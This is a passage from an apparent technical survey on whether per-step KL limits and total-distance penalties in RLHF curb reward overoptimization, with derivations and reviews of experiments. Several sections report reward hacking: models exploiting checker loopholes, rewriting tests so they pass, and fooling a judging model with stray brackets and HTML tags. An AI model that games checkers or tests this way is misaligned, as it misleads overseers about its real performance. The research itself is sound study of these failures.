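$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\dagger}}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[R]\Big) \le \frac{\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{\dagger} \parallel \pi_0)}{K} + \frac{W^2}{8\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\varepsilon_k$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ limits how many nats further from $\pi^{\dagger}$ the actual update leaves the policy than the exact one would. The errors add up without magnifying one another.

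The first term shows that the distance of $\pi^{\dagger}$ from the initial policy matters little in a long run. Suppose $\pi^{\dagger}$ always gives an answer that the initial policy gives with probability one in a billion, which puts it 20.7 nats away. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda = 10$ and exact updates, the average shortfall over 2,000 updates is at most 0.12. The distance enters the bound once for the whole run, whereas a penalty on total distance would lower the policy's reward for as long as the policy stayed that far away.

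Ackermann and colleagues checked the rule on a summarization task, using a language model with a billion parameters. One run had a KL coefficient of 0.3 and reset its reference every 200 steps. The other had a coefficient of 0.06 and no resets. Five stages at 0.3 are equivalent to a single penalty of 0.06, so the two runs should match at step 1,000 if training finds the exact solutions. The researchers compared them at step 1,200 and found similar proxy rewards but different gold scores, so the two policies were not the same.

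### Why the divergences cannot simply be added

The total divergence after many updates can be very different from the divergence of one update multiplied by the number of updates, as an example with normally distributed scores shows.

Suppose the proxy score $R$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 under the initial policy. Tilting the policy by $e^{aR}$ moves the mean to $a$ and leaves the variance at 1. The tilt depends only on the score, so the KL divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their score distributions, which is $a^2/2$.

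With $\lambda = 10$, each update raises the mean by 0.1 and moves the policy $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$ nats from the previous policy. After 100 updates the mean is 10, and the policy is $10^2/2 = 50$ nats from the initial one. The 100 per-update divergences add up to only 0.5 nats.

An exact identity shows where the rest comes from:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \parallel \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k-1} \parallel \pi_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \parallel \pi_{k-1}) + \sum_y \big(\pi_k(y) - \pi_{k-1}(y)\big)\ln\frac{\pi_{k-1}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

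The last term is positive when an update moves more probability onto answers that earlier updates already made more likely. In the normal example, the hundredth update raises the total divergence from 49.005 to 50 nats. The update's own divergence accounts for 0.005 of this increase, and the last term accounts for the other 0.99. If an update reverses an earlier one, the last term is negative and the total falls.

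For small updates of this kind, the sum of the separate divergences is approximately the total gain in proxy reward divided by $2\lambda$, so it does not depend mainly on where the policy ends up. With $\lambda = 100$ and 1,000 updates, the policy in the normal example would reach the same point, 50 nats from the initial policy, but the divergences would add up to only 0.05 nats. Splitting the same total change into smaller updates can make the sum arbitrarily small.

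### Shared and unrelated directions

How fast the total grows depends on whether the updates point the same way. Suppose answers have many independent features, such as length or formality, each normally distributed with variance 1 under the initial policy. An update shifts the means of these features and leaves their variances unchanged. If $\delta_i$ is the list of shifts in update $i$, the total divergence after $k$ updates is

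$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i\Big\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i<j}\delta_i\cdot\delta_j$$

The first sum on the right adds the divergences of the separate updates. The second adds a product for each pair of different updates, which depends on how closely their directions align. The total grows in proportion to $k$ when the directions are unrelated, because these products average to zero, and in proportion to $k^2$ when all updates are identical.

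Real updates probably combine a consistent push from the reward with noise from the particular batch. Suppose the push is the same every time and makes up a tenth of each update's squared length, and the rest is unrelated noise. For updates of 0.005 nats, the expected totals are as follows.

| Number of updates | Unrelated directions | One tenth shared | Identical directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 nats | 0.10 nats | 0.5 nats |
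| 30 | 0.15 nats | 0.59 nats | 4.5 nats |
| 100 | 0.5 nats | 5.45 nats | 50 nats |

After 100 updates, the tenth that all the updates share accounts for 5 of the 5.45 nats of drift. Even a small part of each update therefore causes most of the drift over a long run, as long as its direction stays the same.

Quadratic growth stops when the policy runs out of better answers. With only two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed 0.693 nats. The 50 nats in the normal example require scores ten standard deviations above the initial average, which fewer than one in $10^{23}$ initial answers would reach. Kwa and colleagues' sample of roughly normal scores was only large enough to reach about four standard deviations. It is a separate question whether a real reward model gives scores beyond that range, and whether training can find the answers that earn them.

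A total-distance penalty changes the arithmetic because it pulls every update back towards the same fixed policy. Suppose each update maximizes the reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the previous policy and minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the initial one. The policy after $k$ updates is then the tilt $\pi_0(y)\,e^{a_k R(y)}$, renormalized, with

$$a_k = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[1 - \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}\right)^k\right]$$

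The exponent approaches $1/\beta$ whatever the value of $\lambda$. In the normal example with $\beta = 1$, the policy settles 0.5 nats from the initial policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 19.9 nats away after 100 updates and settles at 50. The step penalty affects how quickly the policy approaches its final distance but not the distance itself, which depends on the total-distance penalty.

### From one in a billion to near certainty

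Rare behaviour makes the same point more sharply. Suppose a model behaves in a certain way once in a billion answers, and an update raises this to once in a thousand without changing anything else. The KL divergence of the new policy from the previous one is

$$0.001 \times \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-9}} + 0.999 \times \ln\frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-9}} \approx 0.0128 \text{ nats}$$

The behaviour has become a million times as likely but is still rare, so it contributes little to the average. With the previous policy first, as in TRPO, the divergence is only about 0.001 nats. Under TRPO's usual limit of 0.01 nats, a single update could raise the behaviour's probability from one in a billion to almost one in a hundred.

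If each further update also moves the policy 0.0128 nats towards the behaviour, its probability grows as follows:

| Further updates | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 15 | 87% |
| 19 | 99.99% |

The 20 updates have divergences that add up to 0.26 nats. The final policy is 20.7 nats from the initial one.

Geometry explains why so few updates are enough. For a given prompt, taking the square root of each probability turns a policy into a point on a sphere of radius 1, and any two such points are at most 90 degrees apart. A small update of $\delta$ nats moves the point by about $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ radians, or about 4 degrees for 0.01 nats. About 22 updates of that size in the same direction therefore cover the full 90 degrees, even though the KL divergence between the first and last policies can be enormous.

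These figures describe what a KL limit permits. The rare behaviour would almost certainly be missing from the batch, so training could make the first jump only indirectly, through an update based on more common answers that also makes the behaviour more likely. Once the behaviour occurs in one answer in a thousand, a batch of 512 answers has a 40% chance of containing it, and ordinary reinforcement can then increase its frequency further.

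A fixed penalty on each update slows the policy but doesn't change where it ends up. Shu and colleagues consider a group of answers whose rewards all exceed those of the other answers by at least $\gamma$. Each exact update multiplies the group's odds (its probability divided by that of all other answers) by at least $e^{\gamma/\lambda}$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, a group that starts at a probability of one in a billion passes 50% by the 208th update. If the gap is exactly 1, no update moves the policy more than about 0.00125 nats. The result depends on exact updates, which change the probabilities even of answers that have never been sampled. It also requires the group's initial probability to be above zero, as Shu and colleagues emphasize.

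### Repeated clipping

PPO's clipping limits the relative growth of a token's probability in each update, so the allowed growth compounds. If the probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in every update, a token that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.85 after 37 updates, and the 38th could take it to 1. A token that starts at one in a billion needs 114 updates to reach 1.

The last part of the rise may take longer, because other tokens have to become less likely. If their combined probability can fall by at most a fifth per update, the token needs 52 updates to pass 99%. That is still just over 1% of the roughly 3,900 updates in Ziegler and colleagues' summarization run. These counts are not strict minimums, because ratios can leave the clipping range.

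An answer's probability can change much faster than a token's, since it is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each of 114 tokens becomes 1.2 times as likely, the answer becomes about a billion times as likely in one update, without any ratio leaving the range. This extreme case requires that no token's probability was above 0.83 before the update. With a 5% increase per token, well inside the range, a 114-token answer still becomes 260 times as likely.

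### Measured growth during training

When Gao and colleagues trained language models with PPO and no KL penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. They contrast this with taking the best of $n$ samples from the initial policy, where the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. That is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples, and raising $n$ to 60,000 adds only 4 more. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, while best-of-$n$ always samples from the initial policy.

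A quadratic curve is expected if the updates largely share a direction, but it does not prove that they do, because unrelated updates would produce a similar curve if each moved the policy further than the one before. Gao and colleagues rely on the same idea when they analyse repeated rounds of training, where they assume that the square root of the KL divergence adds up from round to round. The distance also depends on more than the number of steps. A policy with 6 billion parameters moved less in the same number of steps than one with 1.2 billion, and the divergence levelled off with the stronger KL penalties, as the formula with both penalties predicts.

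*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) provides indirect evidence. It reports that the proxy reward rose approximately in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The paper explains this with a small-change approximation, in which the reward changes in proportion to the change in the policy and the KL divergence in proportion to its square. It concludes that most of the training stayed within the range where this approximation holds. But in the normal example, the score rises by $a$ while the divergence is $a^2/2$, so the increase is proportional to the square root of the divergence at any distance. The reported relationship is therefore also compatible with a policy that has moved a long way.

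The evidence is less precise for reasoning models. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to write long chains of reasoning, states that the policy can diverge significantly from the initial model during such training. Its rule-based reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, and its objective has no KL term to limit the drift.

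## The argument that step limits give no protection, premise by premise

The way small updates add up suggests a general argument against relying on step limits:

1. The proxy reward is reliable only in the validated region.
2. A step limit compares the policy only with the previous policy.
3. A fixed proxy keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.
4. Nothing limits the number of updates.

A step limit therefore delays the policy from leaving the validated region but does not prevent it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* reaches a similar conclusion for image generators trained without a term that keeps them close to their initial version.

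The argument also needs an unstated assumption, that the outputs with the highest proxy reward lie outside the validated region. If people had checked the highest-scoring outputs and found them good, the policy could maximize the proxy reward without harm.

### Stopping after a fixed number of updates

Every run ends, and if the developer fixes the number of updates in advance, a step limit does bound the total distance. Total variation distance, unlike KL divergence, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance after $k$ updates is at most the sum of the $k$ separate distances. By Pinsker's inequality, an update of at most $\delta$ nats covers at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which gives

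$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_k, \pi_0) \le k\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ nats for whole answers, the bound is 0.35 after five updates. After 15 it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so it rules nothing out. With $\delta = 0.000001$ it stays below 1 for about 1,400 updates.

A limit on probability ratios would give a stronger guarantee if it applied to whole answers. If no answer could become more than 1.2 times as likely in one update, then after ten updates none would be more than 6.2 times as likely as it was at the start. Any harm that the proxy ignores could grow at most 6.2 times, as with a quantilizer, and the policy would be within 1.8 nats of the initial one. PPO does not provide this guarantee, because it clips the ratios of individual tokens, and those ratios can still leave the clipping range.

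In these bounds, the protection comes from the stopping rule. A developer who doubles the step penalty and then runs twice as many exact updates ends with the same policy as before. A run that stops when the proxy reward levels off, or when the computing budget runs out, may end far outside the validated region. A stopping point chosen for its effect on the true reward can work well. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected their gold score much as stopping earlier did.

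### Time to notice trouble

Small updates also give people time to notice that something is going wrong. In the earlier example with exact updates and a step penalty of 10, a behaviour that starts at one in a billion does not pass 1% until the 162nd update, and it passes 50% at the 208th. Someone who reads 100 new outputs after every 20 updates has a 59% chance of seeing an example after update 160 and a 99.8% chance after update 180, when the behaviour makes up 6% of outputs. With a step penalty of 100, the rise from 1% to 50% takes 460 updates instead of 46, which gives people ten times as many opportunities to catch it.

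This helps only if someone reads new outputs and can recognize the fault, because the proxy reward may not reflect it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct product and some wrong answers the researchers had chosen. They compared two repairs that removed equally many of the checker's errors. One removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on one problem each. The checker's average score stayed at 0.973 or above after both repairs. True accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the first repair than with the second, and the gap was 38 points when they tripled the learning rate.

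The decline must also be gradual enough to catch. Even the smooth process in the example would look abrupt to an observer, because the behaviour stays below 1% for the first 161 updates and then becomes dominant in the next 47.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early study of sudden changes. The researchers trained agents in four simulated environments on nine flawed proxies. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of those it dropped sharply as the agents' behaviour changed in kind. All four sharp drops were in the traffic and epidemic simulations, where the researchers used PPO. However, these drops came from comparing separately trained networks of different sizes, so they do not show how suddenly a single run can change. The researchers also varied the length of training in an Atari game, where the proxy and true rewards rose together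 at first, but further training lowered the true reward.

In newer experiments, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) trained language models in 325 runs on programming problems with known loopholes, such as a check that the model could satisfy by writing its own weak tests. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole. Policies that exploited the loophole more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Timing also varied between runs with identical settings, so one run is a poor guide to when to stop the next. When the researchers predicted the median onset of five runs from five others of the same recipe, the error averaged 23.5%.

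Deng and colleagues did better with a simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model. The simulator's predictions for new recipes were off by 11.3%. The researchers used it to choose the order of the training problems. In real runs, the chosen orders delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones, and accuracy measured before onset was slightly higher. So a developer can gain time without tightening the step limit. The researchers could date the onset because they knew the loopholes and had a full set of tests for each problem, but developers have neither when a fault is new.

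The early trend can also mislead. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but still failed them. Between steps 10 and 25, they mostly made genuine attempts at the problems. After that, successful rewriting became dominant. A check at step 20 would therefore have suggested that the rewriting was going away. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

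### Whether the proxy keeps pushing the same way

Gradients are very noisy, but the noise does not keep drift small for long. In the earlier calculation, a tenth of each update was common to all updates, and that shared part caused most of the drift after 100 updates.

The push can also vanish, because under GRPO a group in which every answer has the same reward contributes no gradient. With pass-or-fail rewards and eight answers per group, this happens in under 1% of groups at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90%, and 92% at 99%.

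With a pass-or-fail reward, the drift that exact updates cause has a limit. If the initial policy passes a fraction $p$ of the time on a prompt, repeated updates move it toward a policy that gives only passing answers, in their original proportions. That policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is $\ln(1/p)$, or 2.3 nats for a pass rate of 10%, and further updates can't raise the drift above this value. A reward model gives graded scores, which rarely tie exactly, so updates can keep changing the policy for as long as it finds higher-scoring answers.

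Lambert's lecture includes a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained without a KL penalty. Over about a million answers, its reward from a rule-based checker kept rising, while its KL divergence from the initial policy rose at first and then fluctuated. This is consistent with updates pushing the policy less as more answers pass the checker, though one run cannot establish the cause.

The gradient also vanishes when every answer exploits the checker, so a vanishing gradient does not mean that the answers are good. Early in training, it may be zero because no sampled answer has yet used the exploit. An exploit with a probability of one in a thousand has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 answers to a prompt and a 6.2% chance among 64. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per prompt could make hacking start earlier, as this calculation would suggest.

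Even with a fixed reward, the push on a particular answer can change direction. Suppose the same wrong answer is equally likely on every prompt, the checker accepts it on a fraction $u$ of them, and the average pass rate is $V$. Its advantage is $1-V$ where the checker accepts it and $-V$ elsewhere. If updates on every prompt affect the answer's overall probability equally, the average push is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

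Li and colleagues derive a more general version of this result. If the checker accepts an answer on half the prompts, training makes that answer more likely when the pass rate is 40% and less likely once the pass rate reaches 70%. If the checker accepts the answer on every prompt, training never makes it less likely.

In their experiments, wrong answers made up about 13% of what the checker accepted before training, averaged over problems. After training, the share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, with individual runs between 2% and 56%. Training on a fixed checker can therefore remove scattered errors, but this does not work for an error the checker makes on every problem.

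### The bias towards nearby solutions

A step limit does not depend on the initial policy, but reinforcement learning may still favour solutions close to that policy. It trains on the current policy's own samples, so it directly reinforces only answers that the current policy already gives. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from another source.

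The study trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning on the language models used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. For each method, the study trained dozens of models with different settings. It then tested abilities that the training had not targeted, using six benchmarks for the language models and a drawer-opening task for the robot, and compared the models with the best trade-offs between the new task and these other abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing other abilities, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

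To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to recognize images of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and plotted the accuracy it lost on clothing against the KL divergence of the initial policy from the trained one, measured on the digits. A quadratic curve fitted the results with $R^2 = 0.96$, meaning that it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. No measure of how far the network's weights had moved explained more than 58%. The corresponding fit for language models was weaker, with $R^2 = 0.71$. In his lecture, Lambert quotes only the 0.96 from the digit task.

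Two further tests support the explanation that training on the policy's own samples leads to smaller shifts. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers performed like GRPO. A method that trained on both correct and incorrect answers from other sources performed like supervised fine-tuning. On the digit task, the researchers calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

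These results weaken the case that a policy without a total-distance penalty will drift far from the initial policy, but they do not show that step limits keep it close. In the language-model runs, GRPO made only one or two passes over each batch, so clipping probably contributed little. The comparison also shows only relative drift, since a policy can move less than one trained to imitate another model and still move a long way.

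Forgetting also differs from overoptimization. Shenfeld and colleagues measured whether models kept their other abilities after training on tasks where the reward checked for a correct result. They did not test what happens when the reward is wrong.

They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing policy closest to the initial one. But that policy may mostly exploit the checker. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The initial policy has a 1% chance of giving the correct answer, a 9% chance of giving a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a 90% chance of giving an answer that the checker rejects.

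| Policy | Correct | Wrong but accepted | KL divergence from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 1% | 9% | 0 |
| Nearest policy that always passes | 10% | 90% | 2.30 nats |
| Always wrong but accepted | 0% | 100% | 2.41 nats |
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 4.61 nats |

The nearest policy that always passes is wrong nine times out of ten, and the policy that is always correct is twice as far from the initial policy. The nearest passing policy still gives the correct answer ten times as often as the initial policy does. This is somewhat reassuring unless the accepted wrong answer does more damage than the rejected one, for example by tampering with the tests.

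Ordinary training can do worse than the theorem suggests. The proof assumes that the policy fits the passing answers almost exactly at each step, and that the possible policies form an exponential family, which, as the paper acknowledges, is not generally true of neural networks. Li and colleagues give the behaviour of plain gradient ascent when each answer has its own parameter. For two answers that both pass,

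$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} \propto (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

where $V$ is the pass rate on that prompt. The answer that starts ahead pulls further ahead until nearly everything passes. In the example, gradient ascent reduces the correct answer from 1% to 0.4% by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. The policy is then 2.31 nats from the initial one, so it has stayed about as close as the theorem would lead one to expect, yet its accuracy has fallen. This calculation uses infinitely small steps, so a tighter step limit would not help. If the correct answer had started ahead of the accepted wrong one, the same process would have favoured it.

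Training on a policy's own samples may not preserve old behaviour either. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse a simple model with one old and one new kind of behaviour. In their version of reinforcement learning, the old behaviour survives because the target distribution explicitly includes it. They also show that TTT-Discover, which trains on samples from the current policy or one close to it, can still move all probability to whichever behaviour earns more reward if its KL penalty is too weak.

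### Faults close to the initial policy

The validated region may contain faulty outputs, because people check only a sample of outputs. A policy can start producing these outputs without moving far from the initial policy, in which case neither a step limit nor a total-distance penalty helps much.

*GARDO* (2025), which presents a method for training image generators, shows this with the exponential tilt. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, their relative probability under the best penalized policy is

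$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)} = e^{(R(y_1) - R(y_2))/\beta}$$

The reference policy has cancelled out, so which answer is more likely depends only on the proxy. Suppose these are the only two answers, and the proxy mistakenly scores the worse one half a point higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the worse answer becomes 148 times as likely as the better one. The policy is then 0.65 nats from the initial policy, far below Ziegler and colleagues' targets. About ten updates of 0.01 nats each could produce this change.

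A penalty on total distance from the initial policy can preserve faults that training would otherwise remove. Li and colleagues ran experiments in which the checker accepted certain wrong answers, each on only one problem. A KL coefficient of 0.3 kept the mix of right and wrong among accepted answers the same as in the initial policy. True accuracy was 82%, compared with 98% without the penalty.

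Pan and colleagues tested whether bad policies can be detected by their distance from a trusted one. They chose a trusted policy with acceptable true reward and used three measures of how far other policies' actions differed from its own. Each measure's score was the probability that a problematic policy would be farther from the trusted policy than an acceptable one would, so guessing would score 50%. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, scored 89% on one task and 45% on another. Each of the three measures scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The sample was small, with 10 to 23 policies per task, but the results give little reason to rely on distance instead of checking outputs.

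A proxy may be reliable far from the initial policy. A rule that checks only the final answer can work equally well on an unfamiliar chain of reasoning, as long as it can read the answer's format. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, and they propose penalizing the size of the policy gradient instead. This steers training towards solutions where small parameter changes have little effect on the proxy reward. They expect the proxy to be more accurate for these solutions.

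### Whether step limits make matters worse

One could go further and argue that step limits do harm. When an optimizer takes steps that are too large, it often breaks down and the proxy reward visibly falls. An optimizer kept stable by step limits can keep increasing a faulty proxy reward long after a cruder one would have failed, and the rising reward looks like success.

Some of the evidence above fits this account. Qi and colleagues' runs without a step limit collapsed on mathematics problems. But their DPPO run with a reward model kept gaining proxy reward while its AlpacaEval results declined. An earlier collapse would have stopped that run, or at least drawn attention to it.

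But large steps do not always cause a visible failure. When Li and colleagues' checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share of wrong answers among those accepted rose during training by an average of 3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and 60 points at 0.003. The checker's score ended close to its maximum in both cases, so training with larger steps exploited the error far more without appearing to fail.

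The smaller steps therefore changed where the policy ended up, as well as how quickly it got there. This contradicts the simplest argument against step limits, that they can only delay the outcome. A likely explanation is that the gradient disappears once nearly every answer passes, so the policy keeps whatever mix of right and wrong answers it has reached. The model had about 100,000 parameters and 100 possible answers, and the researchers varied the learning rate rather than a clipping range or a KL limit.

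To test whether step limits are harmful, researchers would need to train policies with different step limits until they reach the same proxy reward, then compare their true rewards. None of these experiments did that. A collapse also isn't much of a safeguard, because a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, reduce the step size and continue training on the same faulty reward.

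## Experiments with and without the total-distance penalty

Several groups have trained policies with and without the total-distance penalty and scored them with a measure more reliable than the proxy reward. Their findings conflict, partly because some of the runs without the penalty also had no limit on the size of each update.

Gao and colleagues ran the oldest of these experiments in 2022, using PPO, models from the GPT-3 series and the gold reward model described earlier. In all but one set of runs, they used PPO's limit on each update without the total-distance penalty, and the gold score still rose and then fell.

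### The gold score as a function of distance

Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that links the gold score to the distance from the initial policy. This curve fitted their reinforcement learning runs well:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0)}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The initial policy's average gold score counts as zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

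Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. The score returns to its initial level when $d$ is $e$ times as large, which means 7.4 times as many nats. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8, 20 nats from the initial policy. It is 1.5 at 5 nats, 1.4 at 60 nats, and zero at 148 nats. The formula breaks down very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

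The position of the peak depends heavily on the proxy. Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for proxies of every size, but $\beta$ shrank steadily as the proxies grew. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1. A distance that is safe with one reward model may therefore be far too large or needlessly small with another.

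Policy size mattered much less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimization method mattered more, because best-of-$n$ sampling reached and passed the peak at a far lower divergence than PPO did. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how far different methods have optimized a reward.

### Adding a penalty to PPO

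Gao and colleagues used a penalty in only one set of runs, in which they varied the penalty coefficient and the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. Changing the coefficient did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier in training, so its effect resembled early stopping. In the example above, a penalty that holds the policy at 20 nats gives a gold score of 1.8, and so does stopping an unpenalized run at 20 nats.

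A developer might still prefer the penalty, because a penalized run can settle at some distance from the initial policy without anyone deciding when to stop. But choosing the penalty coefficient, like choosing when to stop, requires knowing where the gold score peaks.

At a given divergence, the proxy score was higher with the penalty than without it, but the gold score was no better. The exponential tilt may explain the higher proxy score. No other policy at the same distance from the initial one earns more proxy reward, and penalized training moves towards the tilt by undoing changes that add divergence without earning reward. Because the gold score did not improve, the additional proxy reward must have come mostly from the proxy's errors.

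Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. They also note that the slower drift under PPO's step limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on total distance, but they could not explain why.

The remark is weak evidence that step limits protect the true reward, because every run used PPO's limit, with or without the explicit penalty. "Less overoptimization" probably refers to the smaller gap between proxy and gold scores in the unpenalized runs. That gap may have been smaller because part of those runs' divergence came from changes that affected neither reward model's score.

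### A judging model that the policy could fool

Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty in newer settings, alongside their own alternative, gradient regularization. Their method maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $\nabla J$ is the policy gradient and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularization. For each batch, the training program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients points in the direction in which the gradient's norm grows fastest, so the optimizer can steer away from that direction. The extra work is small compared with generating text. In one set of runs, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds, while regularization lengthened the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

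One of their comparisons used GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. In some runs a rule checked the final answer. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model judged correctness on a scale from 1 to 5, after seeing the problem, the correct solution and the policy's reasoning. Both kinds of run also rewarded the right format. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each policy solved after training:

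| | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The effect was largest for the larger policy, which lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when trained against the judge without regularization. With the KL penalty, it instead improved by 18 percentage points, and with gradient regularization by 30. Ackermann and colleagues observed that unregularized policies produced excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which the judge mistakenly scored highly.

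For the smaller policy, the benefit of the KL penalty is less certain. The averages of 20.7% and 24.2% come from three runs each, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 1.7 points, so the difference could be chance. The results for the larger policy include no measure of spread.

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's performance by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. The rule was also an imperfect proxy, since it gave 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for good formatting, so a neatly formatted wrong answer could score higher than a badly formatted correct one. Unregularized training put too much weight on format, and gradient regularization reduced this.

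Gradient regularization may have outperformed the KL penalty partly because of how the settings were chosen. Ackermann and colleagues took the strength of both from earlier experiments and did not tune either on GSM8K. But they tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for the unregularized runs, while they ran the KL penalty at the lower rate and report no search for a better one.

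These runs also differ from those of Gao and colleagues in taking only one gradient step on each batch, which leaves clipping inactive. The unregularized runs therefore had neither a step limit nor a total-distance penalty, so the fall to 1.9% does not show what clipping alone would have achieved.

When the smaller policy was trained without the penalty, test accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's score kept rising. A developer who could measure accuracy might have stopped training at the peak. The final accuracy doesn't show whether the penalty did more than slow the decline.

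### Comparing runs that all stopped early

Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues deals better with early stopping. It used AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions for language models. The initial policy wrote pairs of answers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the better answer in each pair, and a reward model learned from these choices. After training, GPT-4.1-Nano compared each policy's answers with reference answers. The researchers stopped every run early, according to its win rate during training, and obtained these win rates on new instructions:

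| | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points even though every run stopped early anyway. If the penalty only stopped runs early, it should have added little here. The gain is the clearest sign in these experiments that the penalty can do more than Gao and colleagues found.

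The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the researchers searched for the best penalty coefficient at each size, trying five values for the two smaller policies and two for the largest. Unregularized training has no coefficient to tune, and the best of several noisy runs tends to look better than a single run. Second, the results varied between repetitions. Repeating the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, including the reward model, gave win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% with the KL penalty. Gradient regularization did better each time, with 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%, but its advantage of 2 to 3 points was much smaller than the spread across repetitions.

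Gradient regularization does not penalize distance from the initial policy, so its success suggests that distance is only a rough guide to where a reward model is reliable. A smaller experiment on summarization supports this more directly. Ackermann and colleagues measured the reward model's prediction error on pairs of the current policy's own summaries, using a gold model's choices as the correct ones. Under strong gradient regularization, the error fell below its value for the initial policy. The policy had moved to outputs that the reward model ranked more accurately than the outputs it was trained on. They did not see this drop in error with a KL penalty.

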